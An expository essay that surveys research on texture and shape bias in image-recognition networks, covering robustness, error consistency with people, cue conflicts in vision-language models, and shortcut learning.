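### Raising a network like an infant

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Neural networks are trained on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference contributes to texture bias.

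They combined decades of measurements of human vision, from birth to age 25, into three curves for sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. During training, a program altered each picture to match the network's simulated age. In one version, each pass through the training data stood for two months of life, so 150 passes took the network from birth to 25.

The colour step is the simplest. If S is colour sensitivity at a given age, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult, then:

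picture shown = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

At S = 0.25, the network gets a picture with a quarter of its normal colour. For sharpness, the program blurs the picture, less and less as the network's simulated age increases. For contrast, it breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls as contrast sensitivity matures. All the tests used normal, sharp pictures.

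Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a small dataset and found that those with more shape bias tended to have lower accuracy. They picked three to represent the range and applied them unchanged to ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The setting that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced setting reached a shape bias of 83%, but its accuracy was 4.3 points lower. The setting that favoured shape reached 90%, which is within the human range. The balanced setting also raised shape bias substantially in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

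Blur, which earlier researchers had concentrated on, contributed little. Shape bias was 41% with only the sharpness curve and 73% with only the contrast curve, compared with 85% with all three curves. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that an object's overall structure produces strong contrasts, while much of the weak contrast in a picture is surface texture. Deleting weak waves therefore removes texture and leaves the structure, whereas blur softens the fine detail of both.

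The order of the pictures also mattered. In a control experiment, a network that received the same range of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order ended up clearly less shape-biased than the one that matured in sequence. This is hard to explain if the altered pictures only added variety. A network that matures in sequence favours shape by a simulated age of about 20 months and still does later, when its training pictures again show fur and skin clearly. Early training appears to have a lasting effect, although Lu and colleagues caution that their program only roughly approximates what infants see.

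A shape bias of 90% doesn't mean that the network sees shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on IllusionBench, which is harder to pass by merely ignoring texture. It contains 6,874 pictures of scenes whose parts are arranged to form one of 16 hidden shapes. A standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on stylized pictures in 14.3%, and the developmental network with the strongest shape bias in 36.2%. The gap between the last two suggests that the developmental network learned something about whole shapes that stylized training doesn't teach.

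### The robustness claim

The title of the Tübingen texture paper also states that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". This is plausible because noise, rain and snow easily disturb fine texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. It would also explain why people cope so well with damaged pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the network trained on stylized images with the kinds of distortion they had used in earlier comparisons with people, including noise, low contrast and eidolons. It did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy, although it had never trained on any of them. This was striking because networks trained directly on one kind of noise had failed on others the year before.

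They then tested several networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Its corruption error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. They also used the networks as the basis of an object detector, which has to draw a box around each object and name it. They scored detection on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, and higher is better.

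| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error, all 15 kinds | Corruption error, defocus blur | Detection on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 | 88.8 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again (Shape-ResNet) | 76.7% | 73.8 | 71.7 | 75.1 |

Joint training cut the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption. Shape-ResNet, which was trained on both datasets and then again on ImageNet alone, raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues thought shape should help with detection because bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects. Shape-ResNet also had more training, which may account for some of its advantage.

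The second row doesn't fit their explanation well. The network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, yet its corruption error and detection score were no better than the ordinary network's. It was much less accurate on clean photographs, so corruption must have reduced its accuracy less. But both measures improved only when training also included ordinary photographs.

Blur is a second difficulty. It was the only distortion in the Tübingen tests on which the stylized network did worse than the ordinary one, even though blur spares the rough outline and so should favor a network that relies on shape. On ImageNet-C, the stylized network's error for defocus blur was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings had filled the training pictures with fine detail and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges.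 If so, the network depends on a kind of shape cue that blur removes along with the texture. Joint training helped with most kinds of blur, but not with zoom blur.

### Did shape bias cause the gain?

Stylizing a photograph makes its texture useless for identifying the object, which pushes a network to rely on shape. Like any data augmentation, it also makes the training images more varied, and that could improve robustness by itself. To find out which effect matters for robustness, researchers had to change one without the other.

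Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the components of Stylized-ImageNet separately. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on different versions of images from 20 ImageNet classes. One copy trained on edge maps, which are line drawings that a separate network traces from photographs. These contain contours but no texture or painting style. Another copy trained on edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, and another on half-and-half blends of these repainted maps and the original photographs. All these copies then trained on ordinary photographs as well, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the differences in robustness.

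The answers in the table are for 100 cue-conflict images. The fourth column applies the usual formula to them.

| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
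| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers but left it slightly less robust than one trained on photographs alone. The network trained on the blend was the most robust, though it gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization works as strong augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product.

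They describe edge maps as giving a stronger shape bias than stylized photographs, which is true by the number of shape answers but not by the usual ratio (75% for edge maps and 94% for stylized photographs). Their main conclusion holds either way, because robustness doesn't rise steadily with either measure. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with larger networks, including ResNet-50.

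Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary CNNs already have more robust features than they use. The researchers froze all the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only the settings that scale and shift the filters' responses. After a little training on blurred pictures, its accuracy on such pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same adjustment on stylized pictures doubled its shape answers. Hermann and colleagues had found something similar in AlexNet, which usually classifies cue-conflict images by texture. Simple classifiers trained on the activity of its last convolutional layer identified the shape category of these images 78% of the time and the texture category only 66% of the time. A network's texture bias thus depends partly on how much weight it gives to features it has already learned.

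### Shape bias across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because a better architecture could raise both shape bias and robustness, creating a misleading correlation. They tested each network on ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other artistic versions, and images with tiny adversarial changes to their pixels.

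Shape bias did not predict performance across these tests. Its clearest relationship was with accuracy on ordinary photographs, where more shape-biased networks were less accurate. Among networks without adversarial training, higher shape bias was moderately associated with better results, but only on the sketches and artistic versions. This is roughly what one would expect by definition, since such pictures lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of around 50% performed best on artistic versions and under attack, and those with higher or lower shape bias did worse.

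Hermann and colleagues had found a positive relationship between accuracy and shape bias when they compared 16 architectures with the same training settings. That result and the negative relationship can both be right, because a better architecture may extract more information about shape without losing any about texture. Many training methods instead raise shape bias by making texture harder to use, which can lower accuracy because texture is useful on ordinary photographs. Results from the newer REFINED-BIAS benchmark fit this explanation, since Kim and colleagues report that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy make more use of both shape and texture.

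Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that a correlation across 48 networks can't rule out that shape bias helps in some cases. But even the direction of the effect varies across other collections of networks. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained with different augmentations and reports that, as shape bias rises, robustness to changes of style usually improves while robustness to noise gets worse. In the Tübingen tests, stylized training had helped most clearly with noise.

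Kihara and colleagues more recently compared ResNet-34 networks trained in several ways. One network learned partly by imitating the answers of a teacher network trained on event-camera recordings. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it picks up contours more reliably than surfaces. Another ResNet-34 had a teacher trained on edge maps. The last column of the table gives accuracy on pictures with very fine-grained noise.

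| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy under fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 23.7% | 44.3% |
| With added noise | 26% | 25.4% | 58.2% |
| Edge-map teacher | 27% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Event-camera teacher | 38% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 43% | 30.8% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial | 57% | 21.3% | 64.5% |

Networks with more shape bias were not always more robust. Accuracy under noise appears at first to rise with shape bias, which may be why the link has seemed so convincing, but adding noise during training gave as much protection as the event-camera teacher, with much less shape bias. The edge-map teacher raised shape bias a little and made the network considerably worse under noise. Edge maps had also failed to help in the experiment by Mummadi and colleagues. The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias but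 did worse than the standard one on sketches, which contain little information besides shape.

Networks that rely on edges have their own weaknesses. Training with the event-camera teacher helped with heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture but keeps the main edges. Under heavy pixelation, which breaks edges into blocks, the network trained this way kept less of its accuracy than the standard one. Features from stylized training also didn't transfer especially well to other tasks. When Kihara and colleagues froze each network and trained a new classifier on top for 19 other datasets, the network trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures did worse than the standard one on 12 of them. This doesn't contradict the improvement on Pascal VOC, which is a detection task, but it makes it less likely that shape-based features are better in general.

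A common cause would explain why shape bias and robustness so often rise together. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) traces part of the robustness of adversarially trained networks to smoother filters, which block pixel-level noise. Such filters would also weaken fine texture, which would raise the shape-bias score even if the network had learned nothing new about shape. Networks trained on the developmental visual diet were about twice as accurate as standard ones under strong noise, blur and bad weather. The contrast curve contributed most to both their shape bias and their robustness, but it may have produced the two effects separately by deleting weak waves.

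Some papers, such as *ODF-Net* (2026), still cite the Tübingen result as evidence that a shift towards shape can improve robustness. But the shape-bias score has failed to predict robustness too often to be useful for that purpose. The idea that networks become more robust when they learn to use the arrangement of an object's parts has been tested much less, because most of these experiments changed the score without checking for that ability. Stylized training barely improved it on the visual anagrams. The most promising evidence for the idea so far comes from the developmental networks, which got better at finding hidden shapes and also became more robust.

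## Do newer models see more like people?

Newer models recognise distorted pictures about as well as people do, and many of them now favour shape over texture. But two people still make more similar mistakes than a person and a model do. The vision-language models tested in 2026 also differ from people, and from each other, in which part of a picture they follow when the parts conflict.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

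Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's error consistency measures whether two observers, human or model, get the same pictures wrong. It can reveal differences between observers with equal accuracy, much as a teacher can tell apart two students who both scored 80% on an exam by seeing that one missed all the geometry questions and the other all the algebra.

The raw material is the observed agreement, the share of pictures that two observers either both get right or both get wrong. This number is misleading by itself because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

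expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be. Statisticians know it as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are both right on 68 and both wrong on 8, the observed agreement is 0.76 and κ is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. They share twice as many errors as expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they erred on exactly the same pictures, and a negative κ would mean that they shared fewer errors than expected by chance.

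The measure ignores what the wrong answers were, so an observer who calls a cat a dog counts as agreeing with one who calls it a truck. A high κ also doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, because similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that follow different steps but always return the same list.

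The 2020 paper compared 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs with the ten people who had seen the cue-conflict images. It also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its developers had called the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream".

| Pair of observers (cue-conflict images) | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
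| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CNNs agreed with each other more than people did, including on silhouettes and line drawings. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have very different depths and connections. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

I think the cue-conflict figures overstate the case, though.

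A "correct" answer here means the shape category, which ResNet-50 chose for 18% of the pictures and people chose for about 78%. With rates that far apart, they must disagree on at least 60% of the pictures, which limits κ to about 0.12. ResNet-50 scored 0.068, more than half of that limit. Much of the gap therefore reflects the texture bias, and the network trained on stylized pictures, which is more shape-biased, reached 0.195.

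Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because the accuracies are closer. On these, networks that did better on ImageNet also made more human-like errors. On line drawings and cue-conflict images, ImageNet accuracy made no difference.

### The 2021 comparison

By 2021 there were many alternatives to the standard CNN. Geirhos and colleagues tested 24 standard CNNs and 28 models that differed from them in architecture, training task or amount of data. They used 17 datasets, made up of sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, stylized pictures and images altered by 12 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and rotation. The researchers couldn't calculate error consistency from the 2018 distortion experiments, because different people had seen different pictures. They therefore collected new data, for a total of 85,120 trials from 90 people.

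The table shows some of the models. Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network had generated.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Big Transfer (a ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
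| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The gap in accuracy had largely closed. The larger vision transformer was slightly more accurate than people overall, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. But people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

The models' errors still differed from people's. Two people's errors agree with a κ of about 0.39, and no model agreed with people that closely. CLIP came closest. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, made less human-like errors than an ordinary ResNet-50.

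The results behind these averages differed by dataset. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, where people still did better than most models, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On the other 12 datasets, they did not. Some of this difference may again come from the limit on κ, which rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls once it exceeds theirs.

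More training data had the largest effect on accuracy, while changing the training task often had little effect. Most models trained without labels behaved like ordinary CNNs. SimCLR was the exception, and its advantage came from the way its training images were altered. Adversarial training raised shape bias but made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and a 90-degree rotation cut their accuracy by 50%.

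CLIP's success was harder to explain. Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained a ResNet-50 on them, but this network was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 also did poorly on most of the distorted pictures. Training on captions seemed to help only when combined with a vision transformer.

They also suggested that such different networks make the same mistakes because networks trained on the same pictures may find the same shortcuts. If so, the training data should matter more than the architecture. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68, while two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, had a κ of only 0.10. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67), so the evidence supports the idea but is not conclusive.

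### How precise are these scores?

The 2021 benchmark gave each model a single score with no margin of error. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), a Tübingen group that includes Brendel and Wichmann, calculated these margins in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws trials at random from the original data, with some trials repeated and others left out, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much a model's score depends on the particular trials.

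The 95% intervals were so wide that each model's interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. CLIP came first in error consistency on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, but any of the other top ten models could have been second.

The overall ranking was more stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with each resampled one using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The main result from 2021 also held, with people's responses still matching each other more closely than any model's responses matched theirs.

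Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of κ, in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some pictures and responds independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share of results copied. In the example with two observers at 80% accuracy, copying a quarter of the results gives an agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, and κ is 0.25.

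When two observers differ in accuracy, κ mixes copying with the difference in accuracy. At the extreme, an observer who is always right has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. Two people tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model, which gives pairs of people an advantage unrelated to how similar their errors are. For future experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. Many conditions in the 2021 data had only 160 pictures.

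### Shape bias after the standard CNN

Shape bias rose quickly in the models that followed. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, then the highest score for any vision model.

The record lasted only months before Jaini, Clark and Geirhos broke it by turning image generators into classifiers, in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023). An ordinary classifier learns to label pictures, whereas generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn to produce a picture from a description by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture of a dog with a texture of clocks, the researchers added noise to it and had the generator restore it once for each category, using the prompts "A bad photo of a dog", "A bad photo of a clock" and so on. They then chose the category whose restored picture was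 closest to the original. For a third generator, Parti, which doesn't work by removing noise, they directly calculated how probable the picture was under each description.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L, 14 million pictures) | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
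| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

All three generators have a shape bias within the range of individual people, who scored between 92% and 99%. Imagen's errors were also the most human-like of any model tested, although two people's errors still agree more with each other. But shape bias predicts the other results in the table poorly. Parti has a shape bias of 92% but a lower κ than the CLIP row with a shape bias of 57%. Both CLIP rows use the same weights, and changing only the wording of the category descriptions moved the shape bias by 23 points.

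Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise caused the generators' shape bias, since it hides fine texture first. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added the noise during testing, the shape bias rose to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and κ to 0.18. Noise can therefore produce a high shape bias in a network that doesn't otherwise behave like a person. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Parti reached 92% without a denoising process.

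Imagen's results on filtered pictures fit the same explanation. It matched people on blurred pictures but did much worse than them on high-pass pictures, which contain only edges and fine detail. The version tested also received pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show much fine texture.

The generators differ from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training data, so these results can't show what generative training contributes. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the generators' advantage. To isolate the effect of the training objective, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a network that can both label pictures and estimate how probable a picture is. All 11 had the same architecture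 and training data, and a setting α varied the balance from pure labelling (α = 0) to pure modelling of the pictures (α = 1).

They compared the versions with people on six tests, including shape bias, error consistency, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture matter for recognising it. The most human-like version was always between the two extremes, often around α = 0.5. This is better evidence than the comparison of Imagen with ResNet-50 because only the training objective changed. It also suggests that adding generative training to label learning helps, but that purely generative training makes a model less like a person.

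### Asking a model to look at something else

A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model, so a user can ask it about a picture in words. Researchers can therefore ask the model to use a different cue, as the Tübingen group had asked people to do. They could not do this with ResNet-50.

In a 2024 study, Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to a range of vision-language models and asked them to choose one of the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Asking them for a short description instead gave similar figures.

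Gavrikov and colleagues argue that adding language changes how a model uses visual cues, partly because most of the vision-language models had a higher shape bias than CLIP, the image network inside many of them, which scored roughly 60%. But when they compared 11 of the models with their own image networks, the difference in shape bias was statistically significant in only four. The full model had the higher shape bias in two of these and the lower in the other two. Most of the shape bias therefore seems to come from the image network.

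Prompts could shift shape bias, but only between 49% and 72%. Models were often easier to steer towards texture than towards shape. People had shown the opposite pattern: when told to report the texture, they found it hard to ignore the shape.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven other kinds of visual conflict, and collected answers to the same pictures from 54,122 people. None of the seven is a conflict between shape and texture. The closest is a hybrid image, which combines the coarse light and dark areas of one picture with the edges and fine detail of another.

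| Observer | Coarse structure over fine detail | Object over written word | Left picture over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 93.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 56.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 88.0% | 53.3% |

People relied on coarse structure more than any of these models did. How much they relied on it depends on viewing conditions, because fine detail disappears when a picture is small or far away, and an online study can't control size and distance as a laboratory can. The models differed even more strikingly from each other. Within the Qwen3.5 family alone, the preference for the object over a word written across it ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. The ImageNet-trained CNNs of 2020 closely resembled each other, but these newer models differ from people in various ways.

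Every model shared some preferences with the human participants, favouring the foreground over the background and a picture's phase over its amplitude. Amplitude is how much coarse and fine variation a picture contains, and phase is how that variation lines up to form edges and objects.

Prompts worked very well for some conflicts and badly for others. Telling Gemma-4-12B to use the written word raised its share of such answers from 6.6% to 98.7%, but telling it to use coarse structure raised that share only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the image network's output, so the language model had little information about them to use. Training a few extra inputs to the image network, while leaving its weights unchanged, brought the share of answers that followed the intended cue to between 87% and 99% for coarse versus fine structure and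 foreground versus background.

Words are a particularly strong cue for some models. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The mismatch makes them slower and leads to more mistakes. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave CLIP 90 such pictures and had it choose between descriptions of the ink. It chose the right colour about 20% of the time, but identified the written word in 97.8% of the pictures. When the letters were scrambled into nonsense, it chose the right ink colour about 78% of the time, which suggests that it could detect the colour but that a readable word usually overrode it.

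Qwen2-VL, which can follow instructions, named the ink colour in 60.0% of the conflicting pictures when a short prompt asked for it. A longer prompt that told it to ignore the word lowered this to 31.1%, and across further wordings the figure ranged from 24% to 97%. These results show that a single prompt can reveal little about a model's bias. Teker and colleagues didn't test people, and they used older open models, so their results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

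Preferring one cue isn't always a mistake. When two cues disagree, an ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable one, and human perception roughly follows this rule. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether six vision-language models also follow it by giving them conflicting pictures and text. The models shifted weight toward the more reliable cue, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

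### Are networks good models of human vision?

Vision scientists also care about these comparisons because many of them use deep networks as models of the human visual system. Klein and colleagues give the two main arguments for doing so. Deep networks are the only models that can recognise objects in actual pictures as accurately as people do, and they predict the activity of neurons in the visual system better than any other model.

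In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and twelve co-authors criticized this case in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that good predictions don't show which features produce them. A network that uses a cat's fur could predict the responses of a brain area that uses the cat's outline, since ordinary photographs contain both. They therefore called for experiments that vary one feature at a time, and said that networks explain almost none of psychologists' findings from such experiments.

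CORnet-S led the Brain-Score ranking and scored high for predicting neural activity, but its errors on cue-conflict images were much closer to ResNet-50's than to people's.

Defenders have mostly accepted that current networks fail in these ways, but disputed what follows. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2023 that using networks to study the brain is a research programme, which scientists should judge by whether it keeps producing new insights, and that the failures of particular networks don't refute it. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the remedy is to change what networks learn from and how they learn. The results on shape bias give this reply some support, because the same ResNet-50 can follow texture or shape depending on its training pictures, so texture bias isn't a failure of networks in general.

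Comparisons can also make networks look less human than they are. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of computer vision algorithms by 14. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features the algorithms lack, but they had chosen pictures at the point where people fail. When others chose pictures at the point where a network fails, the network's accuracy dropped fairly sharply and people's dropped only slightly.

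In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos distinguished between using a network as a statistical tool for prediction and using it as a model that explains how people see. They concluded that networks are valuable tools and promising models of object recognition, but not yet adequate models. Later evidence fits this judgement. Shape bias no longer separates people from the best models, and the highest-scoring networks come close to people on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. But a model can match people on one such test and fail another, as Imagen does with high-pass filtered and rotated pictures, and its errors still distinguish it from a person.

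## What is a shortcut, and how can one be detected?

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails on different examples where the intended rule would still work. Researchers can detect one by changing the suspected cue while keeping the correct answer the same and checking whether the system's answers change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues set out this account in 2020, with texture bias as one of many examples.

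### Stars and moons

In a toy example, the researchers trained a small network on pictures that each contained one star or one moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but when the researchers placed the objects differently, its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing.

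At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training pictures contain nothing that would tell a network which of these rules its designers had in mind. Ordinary test pictures don't help researchers tell the rules apart either, because all three give the right answers there:

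| Rule | Pictures like the training ones | Objects moved | Object sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | works | works | works |
| Location | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | fails |

A researcher who had changed only the sizes would have concluded that this network recognises shapes. Passing an out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that would fail on that test.

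The type of error also helps to detect a shortcut. A network that classifies by location should call a star a moon when it appears in a moon's corner. If the new arrangement merely disrupted the network, there would be no reason to expect that particular mistake.

Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in nested sets. The largest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. The next set holds the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit, which means they fail on new pictures of the same kind. A smaller set holds the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, including shortcuts. The intended solution is in the innermost set, because it also works on all relevant o.o.d. tests. A standard benchmark shows only that a network's rule is in the i.i.d. set.

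The network in this example was fully connected. It had separate weights for every position in the picture, so a star in one corner was a different input from a star in another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN's design would have prevented this shortcut. Which shortcut a network takes therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data, and they say the loss function and the optimiser also matter.

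### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut depends on a correlation in the data. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a network can do well by detecting grass. Such a network may miss a cow on a beach. One image-captioning system made the opposite error and described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

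Whether a network learns a shortcut also depends on how it combines features. Training a classifier rewards any feature that separates the classes, even if it has little to do with what the object is. In extreme cases, a network relies only on a single predictive pixel. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the blocking effect in animal learning. Once an animal has learned that a light flash predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well.

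On this account, the trouble with the cat in elephant skin is that the network tends to treat texture as the whole definition of an object and leave out shape. Geirhos and colleagues don't object to the use of texture itself, which they call an important attribute of an object.

Geirhos and colleagues also argue that these networks do learn and generalise, but fail "to generalize in the intended direction". For example, standard networks confidently label certain patterns of brown curves as "guitar". A network that does this has extended what it learned from guitars to a huge range of new pictures, most of which look nothing like a guitar to a person, but it may fail to recognise an ordinary object after a small rotation.

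### Rats, students and Morgan's Canon

The paper's example from animal psychology is a maze experiment in which rats seemed to tell similar colours apart but were actually smelling the paint. The result had surprised the researchers because rats have only crude colour vision. When the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Readers have no published experiment to check, because the source is a conversation that Wichmann had with the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019.

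A better documented case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, reports that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see one.

Students take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues imagine Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who has memorised only dates and numbers. The exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had, with three answers to choose from, so Bob gets the better grade. Educational researchers call his approach surface learning. It helps on multiple-choice exams but typically fails on essay questions. They recommend changing the exam, because Bob has little reason to study differently as long as his grades are good.

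In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapted this warning into a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning": researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results well enough.

One way to apply this rule is to test a system that can't have the ability in question. If a program answers questions about a film well without receiving the film, a good score on those questions is poor evidence that another program understands films. BagNets served the same purpose for ImageNet, since they did well without using the arrangement of an object's parts. In a language example, BERT, a widely used language model of the time, relied on cue words such as "not" to pick out the correct line of an argument, and its accuracy fell to chance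 when researchers removed these cues from the dataset.

Morgan's Canon guards against giving a system too much credit, but researchers can also give it too little. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence (what a system can do under ideal conditions) from performance (what it does on a given test). In one experiment they discuss, people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a child who fails a psychological test because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

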